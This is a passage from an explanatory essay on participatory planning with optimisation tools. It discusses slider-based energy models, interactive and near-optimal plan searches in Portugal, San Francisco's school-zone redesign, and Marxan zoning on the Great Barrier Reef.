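Some of the effect may have arisen because the two finished plans already met the carbon target, so people who started with them could stop early. People who started at zero had to move levers before they could submit anything, and they spent longer on the task. Average times ranged from about 9 to 12.5 minutes across the versions. All three groups were equally happy with their plans, so nobody could have detected the influence of the starting point from people's satisfaction.

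It had less effect on people's general opinions. After using the tool, respondents liked renewables slightly more and fossil fuels slightly less, whichever version they had used. A survey question about technologies may therefore be a useful check on a plan built with sliders.

*Visual Decoding Operators* (2026), a study of how people read charts, used a slider with no starting position, and a marker appeared only when the participant clicked. That works for one slider, but with 14 the program can't calculate the cost or emissions until the user has set them all. Starting everyone at zero isn't neutral, because users then have to add and justify each technology. Demski and colleagues suggest using several contrasting plans to show which preferences stay the same whichever plan people start from, and random starting points extend that idea.

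### Sliders in Longyearbyen

In March 2024 Oskar Vågerö and colleagues took a tool of this kind to Longyearbyen, a remote Norwegian town in the Arctic, where 126 people, about 5 per cent of the population, took part. The latest version of the study dates from April 2026.

The researchers computed 56,050 energy systems for the town in advance, so participants didn't have to wait for a solver. Each participant started from a random system and changed its components with sliders, which kept every choice feasible.

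In the county example, with 5 per cent slack, a user who sets A to 40 MW can still put anything from zero to 60 MW at B. If she sets A to zero, the budget leaves only 58 to 60 MW for B. A tool that keeps her choices feasible by shrinking the range for B as she moves A lets her see how the two are connected. But she may mistake a narrow range for a fact about wind power when it comes from the budget.

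The same confusion can affect anyone who reads the results. In my2050, people used a lot of biofuel, but Demski and colleagues point out that the target is hard to meet without it. The amount of a technology in people's plans is evidence of their preferences only when compared with the amount the tool required.

In Longyearbyen, participants weighed emissions and the vulnerability of the energy supply as well as cost, and they consistently chose systems that were more expensive than the cheapest one, by 81 per cent on average. Yet when the researchers asked how much extra they would accept, the average answer was 26 per cent and the median was 15 per cent.

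If the cheapest system costs 100, people said they would accept a cost of 126 on average, but they built systems costing 181. Half of them said they would accept an increase of 15 per cent or less, which is within the 2 to 20 per cent that modellers usually allow. Economists call the first figure stated willingness to pay and the second revealed willingness to pay, because the second comes from what people choose. The term "revealed" fits only loosely here, because people chose by moving sliders and didn't have to pay for the systems they built.

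### Why people chose more than they said

Participants may really have wanted what the money bought, since a remote Arctic town has good reason to care about a vulnerable energy supply. The question "How much extra would you accept?" is also abstract, and people may accept more once they can see the lower emissions or safer supply they would get in return. If so, the 81 per cent is the better figure, because participants gave it with the consequences in front of them.

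They may also have misjudged the cost. A percentage above a minimum is hard to grasp intuitively, and it competes for attention with more vivid things on the screen. The Swiss experiment makes this plausible, since people who used sliders made more mistakes about the consequences without noticing. But it can't show that the same thing happened in Longyearbyen, where the tool and the participants were different.

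A third possible explanation is who pays. A resident who expects the Norwegian state to cover the difference can choose an expensive system at little cost to herself, but she may think of her own electricity bill when asked what she would accept. Both answers would then be honest, and the gap between them would measure how much of the cost she expects others to pay.

Finally, the interface allowed systems costing up to 125 per cent more than the minimum. People take a slider's range as a guide to what is normal, and 81 per cent looks moderate on a scale that goes to 125. *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory* (2018) warns that the range of values displayed can change people's decisions, and recommends keeping it constant throughout an experiment. A constant range makes participants' choices comparable, but a range this generous can still influence all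 of them.

A limit this wide can also lead people with no preference to choose expensive plans. With a slack of 1 per cent, the county's near-optimal plans form almost exactly a triangle, with the cheapest plan at one corner and the plans that use the whole budget along the opposite side. The average point of a triangle is two-thirds of the way from a corner to the opposite side, so someone who picked a plan at random would use two-thirds of the slack on average. Two-thirds of 125 per cent is 83 per cent, close to what people in Longyearbyen chose.

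This is partly a coincidence. The fraction rises when more quantities can vary freely, to three-quarters with three, and falls when other constraints rule out the expensive plans. The proper benchmark is the average cost of the random systems that participants started from. But the example shows that choosing a plan above the least cost is weak evidence on its own, because almost every plan in the set is above it. How people changed their starting system is more informative. If they mostly cut its emissions and let its cost rise, they were paying more to get lower emissions.

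Neither figure is a safe budget. An official who relied on the 81 per cent would be assuming that people understood the cost and expected to pay it. The 26 per cent is unsafe because people can name a percentage without considering what they would lose by sticking to it.

### Checks a designer can run

Much of this uncertainty is avoidable, because each explanation predicts something that a designer can test during the same session.

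The simplest test is to ask the same question in two forms. After a participant has built a system that costs 81 per cent more than the minimum, the program can show it beside one that costs 26 per cent more, with the consequences of each, and ask which she prefers. If she switches, she had moved the sliders further than she wanted, and if she doesn't, her stated limit was too low. Half the participants should answer the question about extra cost before they use the sliders and half afterwards, in case the first answer influences the second.

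The program can also look for a cheaper system that matches hers on every consequence she said she cared about. If it finds one, she has either overlooked it or dislikes it for a reason that isn't on the screen, such as where the turbines would stand. The program should show her the cheaper system so that she can say which. As with the county's dominated plans, it should not make the swap for her.

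**Starting points.** A tool that starts each person on a random plan already collects the data needed to measure anchoring. Randomisation prevents any one plan from becoming the favourite, but each person is still pulled towards the plan they started with. If the starting plans are expensive on average, the final choices will also be too expensive on average.

Suppose that people stop partway between their starting system and the one they really want:

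final cost = k × starting cost + (1 − k) × wanted cost.

Because the starting systems are random, the analyst can estimate k by checking whether people who began with more expensive systems also finished with more expensive ones. As an invented example, suppose k is 0.5 and the starting systems cost an average of 100 per cent more than the minimum. If the final systems average 81 per cent above the minimum, people wanted systems averaging 62 per cent above it. This formula assumes that the starting system influences everyone equally. The my2050 results suggest that it doesn't, so the analyst should estimate k separately for each technology.

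To test whether the upper limit affects people's choices, the designer can let half the participants choose up to 50 per cent extra and the other half up to 125 per cent. The designer can then compare the share of each group that chooses less than, say, 25 per cent, since those choices are available under either limit. If that share is much larger in the first group, the limit is influencing what people choose. A lower average in the first group would be weak evidence, because nobody in it could go above 50 per cent.

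The board should also test whether people's choices depend on who pays. It can show one group the extra cost as an amount on each household's annual bill and show another group the cost as an amount the national government would pay. If the two groups choose similarly, residents weren't counting on someone else's money. But if their choices differ a lot, the board has to settle who pays before it asks people which plan they want.

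Designers should also test whether users can say what their plan gives up. Asking users whether they understood the information is close to useless, given how little self-rated understanding differed in the Swiss experiment. It is better to ask which consequence is worse than in the cheapest plan, by roughly how much, and how the cost would change if the user removed one technology. Designers should compare the scores with guessing, as Xexakis and Trutnevyte did. The slider group averaged 3.54 correct answers out of seven, but guessing on the statements they answered would have produced 2.82.

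People who fail such a quiz should still have a say. Wrong answers usually mean that the screen needs work, and excluding these people would favour residents who are good with numbers and websites, since both skills were associated with higher scores in the Swiss experiment. A tool that anyone can open online can also over-represent some views. People who chose to use my2050 when it first appeared preferred changes in demand to changes in supply, but Demski and colleagues' representative sample did not.

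## Using people's choices to search again

People can understand every plan they are shown and still want a different one. With a large model, the first search can't have produced every plan, and it ended before anyone had reacted to its results. An analyst can use those reactions to search again.

People who build optimisation models for a living expect to do this. In *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 of them in the United States, who worked in areas such as manufacturing, healthcare and education. Several said that showing people a candidate solution brings out requirements that nobody had mentioned. A transport analyst with more than ten years' experience said this happens "99% of the time". These recollections are evidence that seeing a concrete plan prompts people to name missing objectives, as the checklist did for the business students, although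 the 99% is a figure of speech and 15 people's recollections can't establish a rate.

### Four kinds of loop

In the simplest loop, the analyst shows a plan, someone objects to part of it, the analyst adds a constraint that rules that part out, and the model finds the cheapest remaining plan. Everyone can then see how much more the new plan costs.

In the county, if a board member wants no turbines at A, the plan becomes 60 MW at B and 40 MW at C, which adds 50 units to the cost. If she would accept 20 MW at A, the cheapest plan is 20 MW at A, 60 MW at B and 20 MW at C, which adds only 30. The analyst should therefore ask how much she would accept at A before setting it to zero.

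The next objection may conflict with the first. Suppose the farmer at B wants no more than 30 MW there. If the county can build up to 20 MW at A, it can still build 20 MW there, 30 MW at B and 50 MW at C for 1,065 units. If it can build nothing at A, the sites can hold only 90 MW between them, which is 10 MW too little. The analyst should tell both sides about the shortfall and let them work out who gives way.

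A second loop belongs to interactive multi-objective optimisation, in which a person steers the search by reacting to one plan at a time. She names the level she would like for each objective, and these wishes together are called a reference point. The program then solves

minimise the larger of (cost − r₁)/s₁ and (land − r₂)/s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are her wishes and s₁ and s₂ put money and hectares on a common scale. This gives the plan whose worse shortfall is as small as possible.

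Suppose she wants a cost of 1,020 units and 198 hectares, which no plan achieves, and the analyst counts 10 units as equal to one hectare. The program returns A 60, B 10, C 30, which misses her wishes by 15 units and 1.5 hectares. She decides she can spend a little more and raises her cost wish to 1,030. The next plan is A 60, B 5, C 35, at 1,037.5 units and 198.75 hectares. She keeps adjusting her wishes until she likes the plan, without stating a weight.

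This loop is good for exploring trade-offs between modelled objectives. But wherever she moves the reference point, the program returns a plan on the Pareto front for cost and land, so it can't find the plan without A.

In the third loop, people compare pairs of plans, and the algorithm infers their weights from the answers. Suppose a person would pay up to v units to save a hectare. If she prefers A 60, C 40 to A 60, B 40, she is willing to pay 20 units to save 6 hectares, so v is at least 3.3. If she also prefers A 60, C 40 to A 40, C 60, she is unwilling to pay another 20 units to save one more hectare, so v is at most 20. A 60, C 40 is the best plan on cost and land for every value of v between those limits, so these two answers are enough to choose it without knowing v exactly.

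Now suppose she prefers B 60, C 40 to A 60, B 40. Both take 204 hectares and the first costs 50 units more, so no value of v explains her choice. Programs that learn preferences usually allow for slips, for example by assuming that a person picks the first plan with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)),

where d is how much better that plan scores and s is how erratic the person is. Here d is −50. If s is 10, the probability is 0.7 per cent, and the program would treat her answer as a rare mistake and carry on. It would be much better to ask her why, because a choice that no weights can explain may well come from an unmodelled factor.

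In the fourth loop, people pick their favourite plans without giving reasons or comparisons, and the program looks for what is unusual about those plans. This could suit the commissioner who expects a lawsuit at A but doesn't want to say so.

### Five favourites in Portugal

*Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, by Francesco Lombardi and Stefan Pfenninger, tests this fourth loop on a model of a carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal. The model covers electricity, heat, transport and industry, and can place wind and solar power in 18 regions. Plans can cost up to 10 per cent more than the cheapest plan.

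The first search produced 260 plans. Eighty came from looking for variety within each sector, as in the uneven set described earlier. The other 180 came from pushing one technology at a time up or down, with ten plans for each direction, across nine technologies such as offshore wind and batteries.

In real use, people would explore these plans on a website and the five most popular would go on to the next step. The test involved no people. Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences that seemed plausible after interviews in Portugal:

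- low dependence on imported energy
- no heavy concentration of onshore wind farms in any region
- little new infrastructure overall
- little reliance on large projects that need central planning
- little use of hydrogen

For each preference, they took the 10 per cent of plans that satisfied it best and drew one at random to be the favourite. The loop then went as follows:

1. Compare how much the favourite builds of each important technology with the average across all 260 plans.
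2. Flag a technology as wanted if the favourite has at least 15 per cent more than the average, and as unwanted if it has at least 15 per cent less.
3. Search again, pushing wanted technologies up and unwanted ones down.
4. Do this for each favourite, and then once more for the flagged features of all five together, leaving out any that conflict.

For instance, the favourite for low hydrogen use had unusually few electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. It also had many solar farms and new power lines, which an analyst might not have guessed from the preference alone.

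With one unwanted and one wanted technology, the new search solves

minimise a Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + b Σ xᵤⱼ − c Σ xₚⱼ,

within the same cost limit and physical constraints as before. The first sum is the usual SPORES penalty for repeating earlier plans. The second is the total capacity of the unwanted technology u, which the search pushes down, and the third is that of the preferred technology p, which it pushes up. The coefficients a, b and c set how much each part counts, and each further flagged technology adds another b or c term. The six searches produced 45 plans each, or 270 in all.

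Lombardi and Pfenninger scored every plan by an equally weighted sum of the five preferences. They counted a plan as close to the best compromise if its score was within 25 per cent of the highest in either set. About 1 per cent of the first set (roughly 3 plans) and about 18 per cent of the second (roughly 49) qualified. Many of the qualifying plans in the second set came from the search that combined all the favourites' features.

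The new plans also included an option that the first set lacked. Among the first set's plans close to the best compromise, even the one that best avoided concentrating wind farms put most of its onshore wind in two regions. The equivalent plan in the second set had about the same onshore wind capacity, around 20 gigawatts, but spread it much more evenly.

Plans with little new infrastructure became rarer. The search acts on a preference by pushing technologies towards their limits, and favouring a technology means building more of it. These pushes can't express a preference for less of everything. The first set had also included 80 plans made without pushing any single technology. When Lombardi and Pfenninger lowered the threshold to 10 per cent, the program flagged more technologies and each push became weaker. This reversed most of the decline, but fewer plans then matched the preference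 against central planning. They suggest making b and c smaller relative to a.

The program can also misread a favourite when the total capacity is fixed. The county's five affordable extreme plans average 40 MW at A, 32 at B and 28 at C. If the board member's favourite has none at A, 60 MW at B and 40 at C, the program flags A as unwanted and both B and C as wanted, even though she objected only to A. The county needs 100 MW, so without A all of it has to come from B and C.

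### What the 18 per cent measures

The rise from 1 to 18 per cent shows that the decoding works when preferences are simple and steady. The loop began with favourites chosen for five preferences, and the final score measured the same five, so a working program was likely to improve the score. The test would still have exposed a faulty program, and it did expose the problem with infrastructure.

The gain probably didn't come from extra computing, even though the loop needs both searches and therefore 530 plans. At the earlier rate, another 270 plans from the ordinary search would have added about three good compromises.

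Lombardi and Pfenninger used the score as a stand-in for consensus, so it doesn't show whether real people would agree more easily. They say that having more middle-ground plans helps agreement but doesn't guarantee it. A weighted sum is also a weak stand-in, since most of the stakeholders at Bochum rejected one. The Bochum study involved real stakeholders, but it used their weights only to rank existing plans, not to start a new search.

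### School zones in San Francisco

San Francisco's school district has tried a loop with real participants. In 2018 it began redesigning how it assigned children to elementary schools. Families could apply to any school in the city, and many disliked the uncertainty of what they called the lottery. In December 2020 the Board of Education approved a system of zones, each with several schools for families to choose from, but didn't set their boundaries. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes how Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo worked with district staff to draw them.

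Their model groups small areas of the city into zones and makes the zones as compact as possible, subject to limits that keep the number of schools and the mix of incomes and ethnic groups similar across zones and ensure enough seats. An earlier version also included this balance in the objective, but stakeholders couldn't tell how much each part counted or why the program had suggested a particular map. They found separate limits easier to control.

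Perfect balance was impossible, so the loop searched for the closest the district could get. The researchers started with limits loose enough to allow a map, tightened them until no map could meet them, and kept the last set that had worked. Staff then said which limit they would be willing to loosen, and the search continued in a new direction. The stakeholders decided when to stop, and by then they had 260 sets of limits.

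The district also ran focus groups with parent leaders, the city's transit agency and others. Participants compared three maps at a time and said what they liked and what they would not accept. Their feedback led to new constraints, such as keeping zones from crossing parks, hills and highways. An online map let people draw their own boundaries and see how the figures changed, partly to ease suspicion that the district had already decided.

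Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues simulated where children would go under several of the maps. The last column shows the citywide system in use in 2023–24.

| | 6 zones | 18 zones | Citywide choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned within half a mile of home | 31.7% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| Children from underserved ethnic groups in high-poverty schools | 14.9% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Got one of their top three choices | 81.3% | 75.5% | 88.0% |

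Large zones did better on diversity and small ones on distance, so more searching wouldn't have spared the district a choice.

Choosing among the maps proved harder than generating them. A spreadsheet modelled on the one for start times overwhelmed the staff who tried it, and different people ended up with different favourites. That disagreement is a problem for the Portuguese method, which needs a few plans that many people pick. Staff eventually used a scoring system to cut more than 200 maps to about 25. The system removed any map that scored in the worse half on diversity, proximity or predictability, even if a small change in school capacity might have fixed the problem. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues themselves criticise the scoring because a small group chose the measures, weights and cut-offs.

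The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) never used the zones. SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022) postponed the policy to 2026–27 and noted that the maps depended on predictable school capacities. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that the policy wouldn't start in 2026–27 either, "due to district circumstances".

Accounts of those circumstances differ. According to The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*, the superintendent, Maria Su, cited the expansion of transitional kindergarten, a school year before kindergarten. But according to a district document, changes to transitional kindergarten shouldn't affect the zones. In *舊金山聯合學區廢分配抽籤制 學生將自動分配到住家附近小學就讀*, the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal blames the pandemic, administrative turmoil and budget deficits.

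On 13 October 2026 the Board voted for a different system. SFUSD says the new system would guarantee every family a seat at a school near home and still let families apply to citywide programmes, such as language courses. KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026) reports that the district still has to draw the boundaries, and that the Board has until 13 April 2027 to adopt a full plan.

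Some of the earlier work may still apply. The researchers had also drawn 59 areas with one school each, which cut the average distance to school from 1.31 to 1.30 miles in their simulation. But that simulation let families keep applying to schools across the city, so it is a poor guide to a policy that would mostly prevent this.

None of the reported reasons for the delay was a fault in the maps, so the outcome isn't good evidence against the loop. It does show how narrow the loop was, since the loop could move boundaries but couldn't reconsider whether to have zones of several schools at all. The loop also couldn't address what some parents cared about most. In KALW's *As SFUSD grapples with lottery system, parents say they want better schools* (2026), a parent explains that families in the southeast apply elsewhere because their local schools lack services. Moving a boundary doesn't add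 services, such as a counsellor, to a school. When people keep raising an objection that none of the model's variables can address, the analyst should go back to the list of objectives and perhaps to the decision itself.

### Objections in plain language

In most of these loops, people wait while someone translates what they say into mathematics. Language models can shorten the wait. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues built a web tool that let stakeholders request new constraints with a language model's help and see the resulting zones without going through a researcher. They don't report how often the tool got a request wrong.

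Lawless and colleagues warn that such output can look plausible but be wrong, and that people without training often can't check it. One consultant they interviewed feared that someone would get a wrong answer without knowing it. In the simulated conversations about San Francisco's timetable, 35 per cent still did not reach the best timetable, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. Mistranslation probably explains only some of these failures, since a conversation can also end before someone mentions everything that matters.

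Suppose a board member says, "No more than half the turbines at A and B." She may mean that A and B together can have at most 50 MW, in which case the cheapest plan puts 50 MW at A and 50 MW at C. The program might instead limit each site to 50 MW and return a plan with 50 MW at A and 50 MW at B, which puts every turbine at the two sites she wanted to limit. Both interpretations allow feasible plans, so no error message appears.

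One advantage of constraints is that people can check them one at a time. The tool can show the user a plan that the new constraint would remove and ask whether she wants to exclude it. It should compute this example from the constraint itself, because a language model that misread what she wrote may well repeat the mistake when it paraphrases the result. Someone who can read the formal model should approve the change before it affects what everyone else sees.

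Even when the tool understands a comment correctly, it can translate it into too strong a constraint. "The people near A won't stand for this" is a prediction about the residents. If the tool turns it into A = 0, it has made a decision that belongs to the board.

### When to stop

Mathematics can partly determine when to stop searching. If people make comparisons, the program can stop asking once every weight that fits their answers leads to the same plan, as happened after two questions in the county. If they add constraints, the model finds the lowest cost those constraints allow. Once the board has ruled out A, no plan is cheaper than B 60, C 40, so searching again cannot save money.

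It is harder to tell when people have run out of objections. San Francisco let its stakeholders decide when to stop, which is reasonable, but people also stop because they are tired or the meeting is over. A better sign is a round in which nobody moves to a new plan or raises a new kind of objection. Stopping after two such rounds in a row would be a sensible rule.

The county should also set a maximum number of rounds. Lawless and colleagues found that revising a model can take months and exceed the customer's budget. Without a maximum, opponents of any wind farm could keep asking for one more search. The county should set the stopping rule before anyone sees the first plans, so that an official can't declare the process finished as soon as her favourite is ahead.

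Growing agreement is a less reliable reason to stop searching than it seems. A guided search produces plans that resemble one another, so people's favourites become more alike even if nobody has changed their mind. To check whether people's preferences have moved closer together, the analyst can ask them to choose again from the original set of plans.

### How early choices get locked in

Constraints tend to accumulate because analysts add them to answer complaints, and removing one invites new complaints. The analyst should record who asked for each constraint and why, and at the end drop each in turn to see how much it adds to the plan's cost. With limits of 20 MW at A and 30 MW at B, the county's cheapest plan costs 1,065 units. Dropping only the limit at A saves 40 units, and dropping only the limit at B saves 15. A board that sees these figures may still keep both limits, but it will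 know how much each adds to the cost.

Favourites can narrow the search even faster. If the program takes B 60, C 40 as the only favourite and reduces A as far as it can, the budget allows little variation in the rest, so the new plans will be almost identical. The board member might have accepted a few turbines at A in return for a share of the income, but she won't see a plan that includes them. The second Portuguese set was likewise less diverse overall. An analyst can reduce this risk by keeping the first set visible and reserving part of each new search for plans that ignore the favourites.

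The favourites may also reflect the tool more than people's preferences. In the my2050 experiment, the starting plan influenced what people submitted. A loop that treats those submissions as preferences would search for more plans like the starting one and show them to everybody.

Counting votes for individual plans also splits the vote among similar plans. Suppose 30 of 50 people want nothing built at A and spread their votes evenly over ten nearly identical plans, giving each three votes. The other 20 people favour building at A and give four votes each to five plans. The five most popular plans all build at A, so the next search would follow the minority's preference. Grouping similar plans before counting avoids this. It doesn't help a small group of people, so the analyst should also take a favourite plan from each affected group, however few members it has.

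People may also exaggerate their preferences once they know that their choices steer the search. Someone who would accept 30 MW at A has a reason to pick a plan with none there. Asking people for the worst plan they would still accept, as well as their favourite, makes exaggerating somewhat harder and shows the analyst how far each person might compromise.

The people who stay for every round are likely to have the most time or the most at stake. Designers can test whether the refined plans appeal to people who didn't help produce them by bringing in new participants towards the end and showing them the original plans first, then the refined ones.

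## From a proposed plan to a public decision

A plan that people have helped refine is not binding until a public body adopts it. San Francisco's school zones were never adopted, but a zoning plan for Australia's Great Barrier Reef was, after about five years of work. Several of the people involved have since described how an algorithm's proposals became law.

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park covers 344,400 square kilometres, and its zones determine what people may do in each part. Nobody may fish or collect in a no-take zone. According to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Zoning Plan* (2023), no-take zones made up only 4.6 per cent of the park before the rezoning. They were mostly on coral reefs, although the park also contains seagrass meadows and large areas of sea floor between the reefs. The rezoning raised the no-take share to more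 than 33 per cent.

The Authority used Marxan, a program from the University of Queensland, to find candidates for these zones. The developers revised Marxan for the reef because no existing software, including an early version of the program, met the Authority's needs.

### How Marxan scores a network

The planner first divides the sea into small areas called planning units. A network is a choice of which units to protect, and Marxan gives each network a score, where lower is better:

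score = cost + b × boundary length + penalties for missed targets.

The cost of a unit is whatever the planner enters, such as the value of the fishing that would stop there. Boundary length is the total length of the edges around the protected areas. Scattered fragments have long boundaries and are hard to police, so a larger b favours compact reserves. A target is the amount of a habitat that the network should contain, and the penalty for missing it grows with the shortfall.

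Suppose a strip of coast consists of five equal squares in a row. Squares 1 and 5 contain coral, 2 and 4 contain seagrass, and 3 is bare sand. Protecting squares 1 to 5 costs 3, 5, 1, 4 and 5 units respectively. The network should include one square of each habitat, and each missing habitat adds 10 to the score. Each side of a square counts as 1, and b is also 1.

| Squares protected | Cost | Boundary | Penalties | Score |
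|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 only | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Squares 1 and 4 would win on cost alone, but squares 1 and 2 win once boundary length is included, because they share an edge. If the penalty were 6 instead of 10, protecting nothing would score 12, which is lower than the score of any network. Targets in Marxan are therefore not constraints, so someone has to check whether the winning network meets them.

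The reef had 16,000 planning units, according to the newsletter MPA News, so the number of possible networks has more than 4,800 digits. Marxan searches them by simulated annealing. It starts from a random network and repeatedly adds or removes a unit at random. It keeps any change that lowers the score and some that raise it, though fewer of these as the run continues. Accepting some increases lets it escape from a network like squares 2 and 5, where adding or removing any one square would raise the score above 18.

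Because the search is random, two runs can end with different networks that score almost equally well. Planners therefore run the program many times and calculate each unit's selection frequency, the share of runs whose final network includes it. Suppose 100 runs end with squares 1 and 2 fifty times, 1 and 4 thirty times, and 4 and 5 twenty times. Square 1 has a selection frequency of 80 per cent, squares 2 and 4 have 50 per cent each, and square 5 has 20 per cent.

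A high frequency suggests that a unit is hard to replace, given those targets and costs. It isn't the probability that protecting the unit is right. Planners also can't build a network by taking the units with the highest frequencies, because protecting every unit above 60 per cent would leave this coast with no protected seagrass.

In British Columbia, a conservation group called the Living Oceans Society looked for areas that kept recurring over hundreds or thousands of Marxan runs with different reserve sizes, and treated these as the place to start planning. It ignored Marxan's "best" networks. The group gave its findings to the provincial and federal governments, but integrated marine planning there had not yet begun when MPA News covered the work.

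### Principles before maps

Experts first divided the Great Barrier Reef area into 70 bioregions, within which habitats and physical features are similar. A committee of scientists then recommended 11 biophysical principles, listed in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Report on the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Zoning Plan 2003* (2005). Under these principles, no-take zones should cover at least 20 per cent of every bioregion. Away from the coast, each zone should be at least 20 kilometres across at its narrowest. A zone that includes part of a reef should include the whole reef.

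A second committee produced four social and management principles. The committee asked planners to fit the zones around people's uses of the park, recognise social costs and benefits, work with existing management and land tenure, and make the zones easy to understand, accept and enforce.

Only some of these principles could be written into a program. Marxan can check whether a network covers 20 per cent of a bioregion, but it can't work out from "recognise social costs" which of two reefs to leave open. Most of the social principles needed people to apply them, judging by the four tests for objectives and constraints.

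The 20 per cent was a minimum, and the scientists said none of their figures was an ideal or desired amount. *Use and limitations of decision support systems/tools*, published on PANORAMA, a website of conservation case studies, says people often misunderstand this. It adds that a higher share is appropriate in some bioregions where there is less dispute.

### Redrawing what the program drew

Marxan produced footprints, which are maps of possible no-take networks. A footprint marks each unit as either inside or outside the network, but the park has eight types of zone. One of them, the Habitat Protection Zone, allows line fishing and bans bottom trawling. Marxan didn't distinguish this zone from other sea outside the no-take network, so it couldn't help planners decide where to ban trawling but allow other fishing. A later version, Marxan with Zones, can handle several types of zone.

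The program also couldn't directly apply a minimum-size rule. Raising b makes reserves more compact but doesn't guarantee that each is at least 20 kilometres across. A square reserve 20 kilometres wide covers 400 square kilometres, but each planning unit covered only 10 to 30, so planners had to check that enough neighbouring units stayed together.

Leanne Fernandes, who managed the rezoning programme, told MPA News that Marxan was "only a beginning point". Before publishing a draft, her team added other information that people had but nobody had recorded in a usable form, such as which places mattered to recreational fishers.

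Enforcement also changed the shapes. A skipper can't easily tell where a boundary is if it runs 500 metres from the edge of a reef, and parts of the reef may be under water. The planners instead used straight lines between coordinates, which look less natural but let people tell which side they are on. Near the shore, they lined up boundaries with headlands and other landmarks for people without satellite navigation.

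Computation was still useful after all this redrawing, because planners could quickly check each new version against the targets. Suppose a bioregion covers 3,000 square kilometres and the draft protects 700. Fishers ask the planners to reopen a ground of 150 square kilometres, which would leave 550, 50 short of the 20 per cent minimum. The planners can refuse, or they can reopen the ground and close at least 50 square kilometres elsewhere in the same bioregion. They still have to judge which is better, but the calculation lets them see when a series of small concessions would add up to a missed target.

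### Thirty-one thousand submissions

The Authority held the first formal round of consultation from May to August 2002, before it had a draft, and received 10,190 submissions. It received another 21,374 after it published the draft in June 2003. No earlier rezoning in the park had drawn more than 1,009 submissions.

On the second-round form, people could say which zones they wanted to change or remove and why, and which they supported. They could object to a particular zone while the planners could still move it, whereas Boston's protests came after the vote.

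Many submissions contained geographical information, including about 6,000 detailed maps. Staff built a coding scheme from a sample of roughly 2,000 submissions, then read and coded every submission. A database linked each scanned submission from the second round to its author's details and the staff's analysis. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority insisted that submissions were not votes, because the people who wrote in weren't a random sample of the community. Staff considered the content of each submission instead of counting how often a comment appeared.

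This seems right, because one letter that identifies a breeding site can be more useful than a thousand that repeat a slogan. But it gives officials more discretion than a count, which anyone can check. Others can check a judgement about which letters were persuasive only if the officials give their reasons.

The submissions affected the plan. The Authority reports making more than 30 major changes to the draft to strengthen conservation, and says it kept the scientists' minimum levels of protection. *Effective Public Participation is Fundamental for Marine Conservation* (Day, 2017) likewise concludes that public participation significantly influenced the outcome. These accounts come from the Authority and from someone who took part in the rezoning, and people who lost fishing grounds give different accounts.

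### Getting it through Parliament

The Authority adopted the final plan on 26 November 2003, less than four months after the second round closed. The environment minister tabled it in both houses of the federal Parliament a week later. Either house could have moved to disallow it within 15 sitting days, but neither did, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

The reef plan was rushed because an election was coming. For *Barriers to the evaluation of systematic conservation plans*, McIntosh interviewed 37 senior people about two Australian planning exercises, 19 about the reef and 18 about forests in New South Wales. One said the reef plan could have been thrown out if it had not gone through before the election. Several credited the Authority's head, Virginia Chadwick, a former state minister, with the political skill to get it through.

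Jon Day helped with the rezoning and later interviewed other participants for his doctoral thesis, *Ensuring effective and transformative policy reform* (Day, 2020). He compares the roles of science, leadership, the community and politics. He concludes that politics mattered most, because the plan would not have passed without strong political support, and that science mattered less than many scientists assume.

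The ranking is somewhat uncertain because Day also says that political support depended on the other three factors, so the plan might equally have failed without good science. His involvement gave him access and knowledge, but also a stake in how people remember the work. It is clearer that somebody has to win political support while the analysis is still going on, and that better optimisation is no substitute for this. The reef planners had a head start, because the governing coalition had promised in October 2001 to protect every type of habitat on the reef.

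### The bill for the fishers

The government compensated fishers who lost access to their grounds. McIntosh puts the cost at about A$250 million, twenty times the original prediction. For comparison, the park's whole commercial fishing industry had been producing about A$119 million a year.

Part of the overrun came from the approaching election and the marginal electorates along the coast. A more detailed map of fishing income could have improved the forecast of fishers' losses, but not of how much a government would pay to keep those seats. Officials could reduce this risk by settling who qualifies for compensation, and how payments will be calculated, before publishing a draft that shows everyone what they stand to lose.

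Some of McIntosh's interviewees doubted that the compensation package had reduced fishing much, since commercial fishers often moved to other grounds. One said it had "killed the future agenda", presumably because ministers would expect the next plan to be just as expensive. Many interviewees wanted to judge the zoning separately from the compensation. That is reasonable when assessing the scientists' work, but a treasurer deciding whether to repeat the exercise needs to know the combined cost.

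### Approval as the measure of success

When McIntosh asked one politician whether parliamentary approval was the only test of effectiveness, the politician asked what other test there was. Nobody had evaluated the whole rezoning, and the interviewees gave mostly practical reasons: there was not enough data from before the change, money and time were short, nobody had planned for evaluation, and exhausted staff had gone back to their old jobs. A former Authority employee and a fishing lobbyist, who disagreed about much else, both said monitoring should have started before the new zones took effect.

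Underwater surveys comparing fished and no-take reefs strongly suggest that no-take zones benefit the fish inside them, particularly coral trout, the main target of line fishing. Illegal fishing inside the zones makes this comparison less accurate. The surveys also don't show what happened to fishers' incomes, or whether a different network of zones would have done as well at lower cost.

### How a tool changes the conversation

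Gibson, Rogers and colleagues interviewed ten policy advisers about seven conservation policies in Australia and New Zealand for *Factors influencing the use of decision support tools*. Interviewees said Marxan's maps gave discussions about the reef some definition and made them manageable. Officials made little use of Marxan for a network of marine reserves off south-west Australia, partly because stakeholders tended to read its output as a sign of the final decision, while officials saw it as one input among many.

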